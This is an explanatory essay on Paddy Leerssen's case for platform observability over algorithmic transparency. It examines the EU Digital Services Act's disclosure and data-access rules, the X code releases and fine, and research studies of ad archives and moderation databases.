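# Paddy Leerssen on moving from algorithmic transparency to platform observability

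## What is platform observability, and what is it a reply to?

Platform observability is an approach to regulating social media in which the law ensures that outsiders can keep studying what a platform does and what effects it has over time. It competes with a more familiar goal, algorithmic transparency, which means explaining how an automated system makes decisions by disclosing its code, main parameters or reasons. Paddy Leerssen, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued in *Outside the Black Box* (2024) that lawmakers and legal scholars have focused too much on such explanations, and that the most promising disclosure rules in recent EU law instead give outsiders access to data about platforms. Rieder, a media scholar in Amsterdam, and Hofmann, a researcher at the Berlin Social Science Center, introduced the concept in *Towards platform observability* (2020).

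Much of the debate concerns recommender systems, the parts of a platform that select and rank what each user sees. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that they largely determine who hears us when we post online. In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed so that its 2.1 billion users would see less from public pages, including news media, and more from personal connections. The company said that this would be good for people's well-being. Leerssen's doctoral dissertation, *Seeing What Others Are Seeing* (2023), suggested other possible motives, such as selling more advertising to the pages that had lost their free audience. Outsiders had little means of checking either explanation, because platforms deliberately keep their systems secret, the systems are huge and complicated, and only the companies hold all the data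 that a proper study would need.

Leerssen examines the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation on online platforms that has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It covers the content that users post and the harms connected with it. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, meaning platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must regularly assess and reduce "systemic risks", a broad category that includes illegal content and effects on elections, fundamental rights and public health. The DSA has disclosure rules of both kinds. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems to users, and very large ones must also give researchers access to data.

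### The case against explaining the algorithm

Governments have long used disclosure as a light form of regulation. They hope that publishing information will make an organisation visible, that this will produce insight, and that a regulator or the public can then judge and correct what the organisation does. Rieder and Hofmann doubt each of these steps. Companies choose what to show and may make their conduct look better than it is when inspected. Readers may not pay attention, or may have no power to act on what they read. Leerssen reports that the harshest critics think disclosure does harm, because it gives companies a pretext for avoiding binding duties. He draws here on the legal scholar David Pozen, who wants lawmakers to stop treating transparency as a cure-all and use it to support rules about behaviour.

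Machine learning adds a difficulty of its own, which Rieder and Hofmann explain with the example of a spam filter. Users mark emails as spam or not spam, and the system learns how strongly each word is associated with either label. Every word in a new message affects how it is classified, so nobody can trace the result to one or two causes. Ranking models are much bigger. Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt X's recommender from published code in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that the model that ranked posts in 2023 took several thousand features of users, authors and posts as input. A readable explanation of such a model has to leave out nearly everything, so somebody must decide which factors matter most, and people with different interests will decide differently.

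Narayanan objects to treating social media algorithms as black boxes too complicated to understand, since a lot is known about how they work. Most large platforms predict which posts a user will engage with and put those on top. But outsiders lack knowledge of a particular platform's settings and their effects.

"The algorithm" is also hard to locate. According to Rieder and Hofmann, YouTube uses one model to pick a few hundred candidate videos and another to rank them. A single online advertisement may go through a series of auctions, each with its own algorithms and data, before it appears on a page. When the researcher Nick Seaver studied a recommender system from the inside, even staff at small companies found it hard to say where the algorithm was. Because engineers keep changing the parts, an accurate description soon goes out of date.

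Users also shape the results, because the models learn from their clicks and posts, and the recommendations they receive affect what they watch and post next. Rieder and Hofmann conclude that platform companies are neither fully in control of the outcomes nor fully aware of what happens in their systems. The effects also depend on the content, since a ranking principle that works well for music may have troubling effects when applied to political material. Leerssen therefore treats a platform as a sociotechnical system, meaning software together with the users, staff, rules and content that jointly produce its results. This is the objection that better drafting cannot meet. A legislator could demand fuller or more frequent explanations, but even someone who had read every line of the code would not know what the platform was showing to whom.

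### What X's code taught researchers

Twitter, now X, provided a test of algorithmic transparency on 31 March 2023, when it published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would probably show users.

Narayanan argued in *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that "releasing the code isn't that revealing". Twitter released the code for training its ranking models, but not the models themselves or the records of user behaviour they were trained on. Narayanan thought that Twitter could not publish either without violating its users' privacy. Outsiders therefore could not run the system to find out why it had recommended a given post. Twitter did not release even the training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking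 posts.

The most informative item was a formula, and it was not in the code at all. Twitter stored it separately, because engineers adjust it often, and had to publish it separately as well. For each post, the models predict the probability *p* that the user will take each of several actions. The system multiplies every probability by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

*score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ*

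In the version that Li and Gao give, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. A 10 per cent chance of a reply therefore added 1.35 to a post's score, while a 10 per cent chance of a like added 0.05. The code itself did show that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against taking this to mean that those posts reached two to four times as many people. How far a post travels depends on how users react to it and how the system responds to them, and only Twitter could measure that.

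Leerssen cites this verdict as a powerful illustration of the limits of algorithmic transparency, especially because X had disclosed more than the DSA's explanation rules require. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, New York University's research centre CSMaP also complained that Twitter had just raised the price of research access to its data to about $500,000 a year, so outsiders received the code just as they lost the means of checking it. The centre did get a small result from the code alone, dispelling a rumour that Twitter was downranking posts about Ukraine.

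Researchers learned more from later releases. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the version that X published in September 2025, about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back until they found its source or, in 13 cases, reached something that X had not released. All 30 ranking weights, for instance, were 0.0 in the code, because X sets the real values elsewhere. X's language model Grok could label posts as "spam" or "low quality", but the release did not define those terms. Still, they found things that nobody could have learned by watching the feed. The code that runs no longer contained explicit boosts for paying subscribers, although subscriber status still went into the ranking model, with unknown effect. Grok could also label the political leaning of posts, and the system had a switch for logging how many left-leaning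 and right-leaning posts it served to each viewer. According to a comment in the code, the label did not affect recommendations.

Their audit also supports the complaint about snapshots. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the public repository received two substantive updates in the following two and a half years. The second left in old code that no longer did anything, which could mislead readers who did not check.

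In January 2026 X opened a separate, rewritten repository for a system that ranks posts with a model based on Grok. At first this made X less transparent. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and X now withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons". Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, also found the new code less transparent than it seemed. But in May X (2026) added pre-trained model files and a pipeline that outsiders can run from start to finish. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Musk promised to publish the entire code base after a security review and to let third parties check that it matches what X runs. The August release, according to a TechCrunch report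 carried by Slashdot, included the weights, the filters and the model configuration, along with a feature that lets users see whether the ranking systems have affected their posts. X has now published some of what Narayanan found missing in 2023, including a kind of file that he thought platforms generally could not release.

Li and Gao show what researchers can do with such material. They wanted to know why posts that link to low-credibility sites gain so much exposure on X, and suspected the formula. It adds up the different kinds of predicted engagement, so many expected likes can make up for few expected replies. They rebuilt the 2023 recommender, calibrated a simulation on posts about the 2024 US election, and tested different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to close the gap between low-credibility and other posts, and sometimes widened it. Amplifying posts only when the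 model predicted enough replies and quotations narrowed it considerably.

Without the published formula, Li and Gao would have had no mechanism to test. Leerssen's description of the preoccupation with algorithmic transparency as "largely fruitless" therefore looks too strong for a disclosure as full as X's has become. But Li and Gao observed a simulation, not X itself, and they could build it only because somebody had collected real posts. Outsiders can use code to work out what a platform could be doing, but they need data about posts and users to find out what it does, so Leerssen's argument stands on that point.

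### Rieder and Hofmann's reply

Rieder and Hofmann published their article in December 2020, when the DSA was still under public debate. They wrote that transparency nominally describes a state that exists or does not, while observability "emphasises the conditions for the practice of observing in a given domain". Besides access to data, these conditions include technical skill, computing power, money and institutions that outlast a single project.

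Leerssen later distinguished "transparency" from "observability" by where each word directs attention. Transparency means seeing through something to its inside, whereas an observer can also look at what goes into a system, what comes out and the people around it. The people who coined "observability" hoped it would remind people that every disclosure shapes what its readers see. Leerssen thinks "transparency" does this better, because it at least implies a material that light has to pass through.

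The programme has three principles. The first is to look beyond bias in algorithms to the wider public interest, including Airbnb's effect on cities, Uber's on transport and social media's on public debate. Rieder and Hofmann note that companies refuse to share the data needed for independent studies, then cite the absence of such studies as evidence that they do no harm. They admit that "public interest" is a vague standard, but see the vagueness as partly an advantage because the standard has to fit many kinds of platform and societies have to keep renegotiating its meaning. It does, however, leave open who decides which questions deserve an answer.

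The second principle is to observe platforms over time. Audits and periodic reports follow what the article calls a "snapshot logic", which suits things that don't change. The TOSBack project instead uses browser plugins and volunteers to record changes in platforms' terms of service as they happen, without waiting for a complaint.

The third principle is that many different groups should be able to produce knowledge about platforms. A competition authority and a journalist investigating radicalisation need different evidence, and a report written in advance will suit neither well. With machine-readable data, each can investigate its own questions. This work requires trained people and steady funding, so Rieder and Hofmann call for permanent centres of expertise and perhaps a European observatory for platforms.

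They describe four routes by which outsiders had obtained data:

- Under access agreements, a platform shares data with chosen researchers. Facebook did so through Social Science One, a project on social media and elections, which suffered from delays and restrictions.
- Accountability interfaces are tools that a platform builds so that others can check on it. Facebook's Ad Library, through which anyone can look up political advertisements, is the main example.
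- Developer APIs let programs request data from a service automatically. Companies build them for other purposes, but researchers have made wide use of them. One of Twitter's delivered a random sample of all tweets in real time.
- Scraping means collecting data automatically from the pages that ordinary users see. Before the German election of 2017, 4,500 volunteers installed a browser plugin for the Datenspende project, which recorded what Google showed them when they looked for parties and candidates.

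All of these depended on the platforms' goodwill. Platforms restricted their APIs after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and in 2020 Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were collecting its advertisements through a plugin. Rieder and Hofmann therefore want a legal right to data. They acknowledge that every route can endanger users' privacy, and that the right balance may sometimes mean more restrictions than before.

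They write that observability is "not meant to be a radical departure" from transparency, and they still see a role for company reports, legal inquiries and whistleblowers. Observability is also meant to support regulation, not replace it, by providing the knowledge needed to write and enforce good rules.

### Leerssen's part in this history

Leerssen was involved with the concept before it had a name in platform law. Rieder and Hofmann thank Leerssen for comments on their article, and they cite a 2019 study of advertising archives by Leerssen and four colleagues when discussing the shortcomings of Facebook's Ad Library. In "The soap box as a black box" (2020), Leerssen sorted Europe's transparency measures for recommender systems into notices to users, government audits and data partnerships with researchers. Leerssen argued that data open to the public was also needed, because the existing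 measures left too many people unable to take part in scrutinizing these systems.

Both pieces became chapters of the dissertation that Leerssen defended in Amsterdam on 12 April 2023. In it, he examines what each disclosure rule makes transparent, for whom and to what end. The last of its five articles explicitly discusses observability, and the 2024 paper uses the concept to review the DSA's disclosure rules for ranking, content moderation and advertising.

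## How does Leerssen apply observability to the Digital Services Act?

Leerssen sorts the DSA's disclosure rules by whether they involve looking into a system or looking around it. Leerssen disagrees with Rieder and Hofmann over which word better conveys that disclosure never gives a direct view. That disagreement matters here too, because outsiders who receive a platform's data also receive its categories. In the dissertation, Leerssen gives the example of early advertising archives, which covered only the advertisements that platforms had classed as political. Nobody could use them to find political advertisements that the platforms had missed.

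### How Leerssen sorts the rules

Leerssen contrasts transparency and observability rules by their content, audience and format. Transparency rules produce reasons, such as the parameters behind a decision, while observability rules produce evidence about outcomes, such as which posts spread and which ones the platform demoted. Explanations mostly go to users, or to businesses that depend on the platform, in the hope that they will make better choices. But each user sees only one personalised feed and cannot tell how typical it is, so observability rules serve regulators, researchers, journalists and the wider public. A platform can publish an explanation and revise it occasionally, but following its behaviour requires databases and APIs that deliver data in real time.

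Sorted in this way, the DSA's main disclosure rules for algorithmic systems look like this:

| What the platform does | Rules that require explanations | Rules that give access to data |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends content | Article 27: main parameters of recommender systems | Article 40(12): public data for researchers |
| Targets advertising | Article 26: main parameters used to target each advertisement | Article 39: public ad archive |
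| Moderates content | Article 14: content rules and how the platform enforces them; Article 17: reasons for each decision | Article 24(5): public database of statements of reasons |
| All of these | | Article 40(4): non-public data for vetted researchers |

The table's sorting is rough in places. Platforms must explain the targeting of each advertisement to the person viewing it, in real time, which is neither general nor periodic. They must also publish regular reports with totals of their moderation decisions. These reports are best suited to researchers and watchdogs, but contain only the platform's own counts. The table also leaves out regulators. Another part of Article 40, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires very large platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms to the European Commission or a Digital Services Coordinator on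 request. These explanations can be far more detailed than anything a platform writes for its users.

Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating high-reach AI*, sort the same law by the direction in which information flows. Horizontal flows run between platforms and users, while vertical flows connect platforms, the authorities that supervise them and the public. They too find that rules for users are not enough, since users cannot check whether an explanation is true and some risks appear only in the aggregate. Their scheme also covers whether the public can monitor the regulators, which Leerssen's three contrasts omit.

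### Who can get which data

The ad archive is the most open of the four data rules. Under the text of the DSA published by the Council of the European Union (2022), every very large platform that carries advertising must keep an archive that anyone can search by several criteria at once or query through an API. For each advertisement, the archive must show:

- the content, the person or company behind it and whoever paid for it;
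- when it ran and how many people it reached;
- whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups, and the main parameters used to include or exclude them.

The entry must stay up until a year after the advertisement last appeared, and it must not contain personal data about the people who saw it. Because the archive covers all advertising, outsiders no longer depend on platforms to decide which advertisements are political.

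The database of statements of reasons is also open to anyone. When a platform removes, demotes or otherwise restricts a post, it must send the user a statement explaining why and submit that statement to the Commission, which publishes it in machine-readable form. The entries give the type of decision, its legal or contractual ground and the territory it covers. They leave out personal data and do not link to the post. A researcher can count how often a platform invoked its rule against disinformation, but cannot check from the database whether the posts contained disinformation.

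Leerssen concludes that the database "arguably falls short of true observability", and would add web addresses or other identifiers to it where privacy allows. Observers still couldn't see posts that a platform had removed, but they could examine those it had demoted, labelled or demonetised. Leerssen thinks the case for this is strong when a platform acts against political speech, public figures or companies, but weak for sexual images shared without consent.

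Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a very large platform, such as public figures' posts and the number of views, shares and comments they receive. Researchers apply directly to the platform. They do not have to belong to a research organisation, so non-profit groups and journalists may qualify. But they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, ask only for what they need and study systemic risks.

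The platform's duty to researchers is less clear. Leerssen suggests that, at a minimum, the platform must not obstruct researchers who scrape its pages. On a more ambitious reading, it must provide something like CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that showed how much engagement public pages attracted. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, take the ambitious view and expect platforms to set up an API. Leerssen also warns that platforms have a perverse incentive to show less on their public pages, because they would then have less to hand over.

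The meaning of "public" on social media is also unclear. A post meant for a few friends may be open to anyone, and a closed group can have an enormous audience. Leerssen wants a test that considers who is speaking, through which channel and to how many people, as well as whether the post is technically accessible. Some platforms already use follower or view thresholds to decide which posts to include in their research APIs.

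Article 40(4) has the broadest scope, because in principle it covers any data that a very large platform holds, including removed posts and records of user behaviour. Its conditions are also stricter. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, promise to publish their results free of charge, and meet the requirements on independence, funding and security. They must also show that the data are necessary and proportionate for a study of systemic risks.

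They apply to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform has its main EU establishment, which for many large social media companies is Ireland. They can also apply through the coordinator in their own country, which passes the application on. If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request for access. The platform can ask for changes only if it does not have the data, or if access would create serious risks to security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide.

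Leerssen sees a choice here between detailed data for a few researchers and simpler data for many. Coordinators could handle each request separately, as officials do under freedom of information laws, or press platforms to build standing tools that resemble open government data. Leerssen proposes moving from the first approach to the second. Coordinators would keep a public register of successful requests, later applicants would copy them, and platforms would eventually build APIs for the most requested data. Leerssen doubted that regulators would have the money and expertise for this in the short term.

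### An example: a platform demotes news

Suppose a platform changes its ranking so that users see more from friends and less from news pages, as Facebook did in January 2018. The numbers in this example are invented.

Article 27 requires the platform to set out its most important ranking criteria in plain language, with reasons for their relative importance. It might write that it ranks posts by how recent they are, who posted them and how likely the user is to interact with them, and that friends' posts count for more than pages' posts because users find them more meaningful. This could be true whether the platform had cut the reach of news slightly or drastically. The news publishers would not receive statements of reasons either, because platforms owe those for moderation, meaning action against illegal or rule-breaking content, and a platform that changes its ranking for everyone has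 not found that any publisher broke a rule.

A researcher who was already following 200 news pages under Article 40(12) would learn more than anyone could work out from a list of main parameters. The researcher would see that average weekly views of posts from these pages fell by 30 per cent, from 50 million in the four weeks before the change to 35 million in the four weeks after it. They could then break the figure down and might find that local newspapers lost half their views while national broadcasters lost a tenth.

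But the series does not show that the new ranking caused the fall. An election may have ended in the same week, leaving people less interested in news. Knowing how many posts users viewed in total would not settle the matter. Even if they viewed a billion a week both before and after, so that news fell from 5 to 3.5 per cent of what they saw, the fall could have happened without the new ranking. A recommender that learns from clicks would also show less news if users began clicking on it less.

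Separating the two causes requires comparing users who differ only in the ranking they get. The platform could do this with an A/B test, keeping a randomly chosen group on the old ranking. If news fell to 4.5 per cent of views in that group and to 3.5 per cent among everyone else, half a percentage point of the total 1.5-point drop would come from things that affected both groups, such as the end of the election, and one point from the new ranking.

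Outsiders cannot run this test by watching public pages. Liesenfeld (2024), in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA*, notes that some participants in a Commission consultation thought certain effects would only come to light through A/B tests, which Article 40(4) might not cover. Leerssen accepts this limitation in the dissertation, writing that observability tools "rarely provide conclusive answers on algorithmic reasoning or causality". For some purposes, knowing the outcome is enough. A regulator worried that local news no longer reaches people needs to know how far its audience has fallen, whatever the reason, but also needs to know the cause to hold the platform responsible.

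### What explanations are still good for

An explanation would have helped the researcher in this example know which weeks to compare, if the platform had revised its Article 27 notice when it changed the ranking. Leerssen makes the same point about recommender updates in general. He draws on the legal scholar Seth Kreimer's idea that disclosures work as an ecology, in which pieces of information that reveal little separately can confirm or contradict one another.

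Explanations of moderation decisions have a different use, which Leerssen, following the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, calls "justificatory" transparency. They give the user grounds to contest. Suppose a platform deletes a post as hate speech after a classifier flags it. If the platform names the rule and the facts it relied on, the user can reply that the post quoted a slur in order to criticise it, and can take this argument to the platform's complaints procedure, an outside dispute body or a court. A technical account of the classifier would be of little use to the user here, and a database of everybody's decisions would not serve this purpose either. Leerssen's criticism therefore applies to explanations as a way of understanding how a platform behaves, not to their role in protecting individual users.

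When a platform demotes a post, telling the user matters even more than giving reasons. People notice when a post disappears, but a user whose post is demoted may only see fewer reactions and suspect "shadow banning", the popular name for hidden demotion. The dissertation treats notification as the minimum safeguard. Leerssen suggests that if platforms object to the cost of explaining every demotion, the law could relax the duty to explain and keep the duty to notify.

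### The dispute over purpose

Article 40(4) opens platform data for the "sole purpose" of research that helps detect and understand systemic risks in the EU or judge how well platforms reduce them. A study of demoted news would easily qualify, because Article 34 lists effects on media pluralism and civic discourse among the risks. The category is broad, but it might not include a study of how musical tastes spread.

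Leerssen objects that this lets lawmakers, rather than researchers, decide which questions deserve an answer. The dissertation distinguishes regulating "for" observability, which means forcing platforms to open up to outsiders, from regulating "with" it, which means using what outsiders learn to make and enforce rules. Leerssen thinks the DSA takes too narrow a view of how such knowledge helps. In the textbook case, a researcher exposes illegal conduct and a regulator punishes it, but this is relatively rare. More often, research puts a subject on the political agenda or leads a platform to change a policy before any regulator acts. The possibility of scrutiny may itself deter bad conduct. Basic research may prove useful years later, in ways a regulator could not have foreseen when judging the application.

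The restriction also makes it harder to study harms that the legislator did not anticipate, or whether the DSA itself works. Much of the speech that worries people, including much disinformation and political extremism, is lawful, so public criticism may be a more suitable response than legal punishment. Leerssen accepts Rieder and Hofmann's description of observability as a companion to regulation, but says that the law should not treat it "like a deputy sheriff". Botero Arcila and colleagues cite other critics who say the restriction also excludes valuable work in medicine and the humanities. For example, researchers can use social media data to spot early signs of an epidemic, even though the platform did not cause it.

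Liesenfeld shows that enforcement of the DSA can give platforms a reason to respond to outside research, although no article expressly obliges them to. Platforms must assess their systemic risks "diligently", and Liesenfeld argues that a platform may breach this duty if it ignores good evidence that it could reasonably have found. Evidence of a probable link between the platform's functioning and a harm to society can be enough, even without proof of actual harm. The platform may reject the finding if it gives reasons. The Commission cannot open proceedings on mere speculation, but a study can supply the initial suspicion it needs. Proceedings can end in a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

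This is a good reason to give research on systemic risks legal weight, but not to exclude other research. A finding about elections would carry the same weight if other researchers could use platform data to study music. A better defence of the restriction is that Article 40(4) forces companies to hand over confidential information, including data about people who never agreed to be studied, which requires a stronger justification than curiosity. Even so, lawmakers could have chosen a broader standard. When Leerssen commented on an early draft of the DSA, he pointed to "public interest" as a more neutral standard, and it would cover the epidemic study.

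The restriction may matter less in practice than on paper. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, found that outside researchers could suggest cases of systemic risk despite the vague definition, and that many of their difficulties were practical. The meaning of "systemic risk" can also develop. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that Articles 34 and 35 do not mention disinformation, but that it became accepted as a systemic risk through years of research and discussion among experts.

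The requirement that the data be "necessary" for the study could be a bigger obstacle. Botero Arcila and colleagues point out that researchers have to describe the data they need while knowing little about what happens on the platform. Someone who requests all posts containing certain keywords has to choose the keywords in advance, and will miss any discussion that uses other words. Botero Arcila and colleagues therefore want coordinators to accept requests for system-level data, which describe how a whole platform operated over a given period. If coordinators insist on narrow requests, researchers will mostly be limited to questions they already knew to ask.

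## What have outsiders been able to see under these rules?

Facebook opened its archive of political advertisements in May 2018, more than four years before the EU adopted the DSA, so we have a fair record of how outsiders use such a public database. The DSA's other sources of data are newer. By September 2026, no researcher had gained access to data under Article 40(4), which has the broadest scope of these sources as written.

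### Journalists and the Ad Library

In *News from the ad archive*, Leerssen, Dobber and colleagues (2021) studied how journalists had used Facebook's ad archive, now called the Ad Library. They found 203 articles that mentioned it between May 2018 and August 2020 in newspapers and magazines in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands. They also interviewed 12 journalists who had worked with it.

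More than half of the articles (118) only described the tool, for instance when Facebook launched it in another country. The other 85 used its data. Fifty of those alleged no wrongdoing and mostly reported what political campaigns were spending or saying. The allegations of wrongdoing concerned the content of an advertisement in 19 cases, the identity or funding of the buyer in 13, and targeting in only two.

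Journalists wanted to write about targeting, but eight of the 12 complained that the Library lacked meaningful information about it. The Library gave the age, gender and region of the people an advertisement had reached, but not the criteria the advertiser had chosen. Coen van de Ven, a Dutch investigative journalist, could only infer targeting from anomalies. If an advertisement had reached only women, for example, the advertiser had presumably not aimed it at men. Journalists wrote about money because the Library had figures on it. Only two articles in the sample concerned commercial advertisements, about which the Library disclosed much less. Leerssen and his co-authors worry that a platform that decides what to disclose can also steer what the press investigates. This is a good argument for setting the contents of an archive by law, as the DSA now does.

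The interviews also produced the best evidence for Leerssen's general argument. Jeremy Merrill compared spending with views and found that Facebook had charged Joe Biden's campaign higher rates on average than Donald Trump's. Ryan Mac used the Library to show that Facebook enforced its clickbait rules inconsistently. Nick Garber, a local reporter, followed a tip from a union representative and uncovered an anti-union influence network, although he needed further research to connect the named sponsor to its parent organisation. A description of Facebook's advertising algorithm would not have led to any of these stories. The Library's ease of use also mattered, since ten of the 12 journalists lacked the skills to query its API themselves.

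The study could not establish how often such stories changed anything. The effects were clearest when an advertisement broke a law or platform rule, because Facebook then typically removed it. The sample leaves out online outlets such as ProPublica and The Markup, which were among the heaviest users.

A legal duty has not made every archive reliable. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. According to the legal journal eucrim, one of the three breaches was that X's advertising archive was not transparent enough and was hard to access reliably. The other two concerned X's paid "blue checkmark", which the Commission found deceptive, and researchers' access to public data.

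### What 439 million moderation decisions revealed

The DSA's database of statements of reasons is far larger than any advertising archive. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements that eight platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X, filed between 25 September 2023 and 25 January 2024. In 99 per cent of cases, the platform applied its decision uniformly across the EU and the wider European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported restricting some content in particular countries. Automated decisions tended to apply everywhere and to be faster than manual ones, which were more often limited to certain territories.

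Nobody could have learned this from the notices that individual users receive. Member states also differ over which speech is illegal, so if nearly every decision applies everywhere, national law may have little influence on what platforms remove.

The database entries leave out the posts themselves, as Leerssen complained, so outsiders can measure the speed and volume of moderation but not its accuracy. Platforms also do not have to record a post's language, so researchers cannot use the database to check whether automated moderation works differently in languages with little online text for training models.

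The entries are also self-reported by the platforms. Papaevangelou and Votta cite earlier studies which found that X described its moderation as entirely manual in its statements but acknowledged automated tools in its transparency reports. Researchers could catch the contradiction because the law requires both disclosures, but they could not tell from the documents alone how X had made any particular decision.

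Leerssen proposes linking entries to posts where privacy allows, but this leaves many hard cases between a politician's speech and an intimate image. If a platform demotes an angry comment in a neighbourhood group, a permanent public link could bring the comment more readers than it ever had and create a public record that its author had broken a rule. For ordinary users' posts, giving researchers controlled access seems better than publication, and it would still let someone other than the platform judge a sample of decisions.

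### Public posts and the case against X

For some time after the DSA took effect, researchers had less access to X than Twitter had once given them voluntarily. Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, record that Twitter's academic programme offered up to 10 million posts a month in 2021. X discontinued it in 2023 and began charging up to $5,000 a month for one million posts. In August 2024, six months after the DSA began to apply in full, Meta closed CrowdTangle, the kind of tool that Leerssen hoped Article 40(12) might require.

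Failures over access to public data accounted for €40 million of X's fine. The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published a redacted version of the Commission's decision in January 2026 and called it evidence of censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, focus instead on what it shows about X's handling of applications for data. For the first five months X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of them. X mentioned only three employees who dealt with requests, all part-time. It repeatedly took over a month to reply to applicants, but gave them two weeks to answer its questions. The access it offered was equivalent to what any customer could buy for $5,000 a month.

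The Commission also settled several disputes about Article 40(12). Access must be free, and researchers need not belong to an institution or live in the EU. Eligible researchers may scrape public pages without asking first, although a platform that detects them may block them until they show that they qualify. The Commission read "systemic risk" broadly, so exploratory research can qualify, and so can a study that collects posts about elections worldwide to understand threats to European ones. This reading addresses part of Leerssen's objection to restricting research purposes, but a study unconnected to systemic risks still doesn't qualify.

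Researchers can also go to court themselves, at least in Germany. On 17 February 2026 the higher regional court in Berlin ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit studying the Hungarian election, API access to public data until 30 June without quota limits. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by lawyers and staff from the claimants' side, describes the case. The court treated access as a right that researchers hold personally and can enforce where they are based, which spares them an expensive lawsuit in Ireland. Other German courts do not have to follow the ruling. The organisation had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue, so this remedy favours applicants who have lawyers ready.

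In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with its decision. X promised free access, faster screening and terms of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping. It also promised an API and better search for its advertising archive. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan, and an independent audit must follow. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

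### What the official tools leave out

Even a platform that approves every applicant can supply poor data. Luka Bekavac, one of the two researchers who audited X's code, and the legal scholar Alice Palmieri tested this by running their own accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the American election of 2024 and the German election of 2025. They recorded every post that the recommenders showed these accounts, then requested the same posts through Meta's Content Library and TikTok's Research API (Bekavac and Palmieri 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*).

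Meta's tool excluded 49 per cent of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18 and 23 per cent of the posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts, and some had reached millions of views before they disappeared. For posts still available, TikTok's tool returned 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a user's browser. Most of the missing fields record the platform's own actions, such as moderation labels and signs of demotion.

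How much this matters depends on the research question. The researcher in the earlier example, who follows 200 news pages, would probably miss little because of the follower threshold. Someone tracing a false rumour that began with unknown accounts could miss half the evidence, and might never learn that TikTok had removed the most successful version. Neither would learn much about what the platform had done. This is a serious problem for Leerssen's argument, because a platform can comply with a data-access rule and still hide its own conduct.

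Meta's follower threshold also shows why Leerssen's proposed test for public content, which considers audience size, has to be applied carefully. The threshold counts an account's followers, but a recommender can show a small account's post to many strangers. Bekavac and Palmieri would treat everything a platform actively recommends as public and protect users through conditions on access. Their approach better reflects a post's role in public debate. But the person who posted it did not choose the larger audience, so the conditions would have to strictly limit republishing names and images.

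Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had collected the posts independently. Two of the journalists in the Ad Library study similarly relied on data from volunteers' browser plugins, and used Facebook's archive to check and supplement it. The right to scrape may therefore be the most valuable result of the X case. But X has promised only to stop forbidding scraping by contract, and could still block researchers by technical means.

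### Applications for non-public data

Article 40(4) could fill many of these gaps. It became usable in October 2025, after the European Commission adopted detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually known as the delegated act. Researchers apply through an online portal, and the coordinator in the platform's home country has 80 working days to approve the request or explain why it cannot, though it can extend the deadline in justified cases. The coordinator also decides how the platform must deliver the data, and for sensitive material it may require researchers to work inside a secure computing environment and take no copies away.

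The act's preamble gives examples of data that researchers can request, including the posts that individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, archives of moderated content and the results of A/B tests. The mention of A/B tests resolves a doubt that participants had raised in the Commission's consultation. A researcher who wanted to know whether a new ranking had reduced the audience for news could ask for the results of the platform's own experiment, if it had run one. The platform's commercial interests may justify stricter conditions on access, but not an automatic refusal.

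The results so far are meagre. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In a lecture on 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that the coordinators had still not approved any application, according to Axel Bruns's summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

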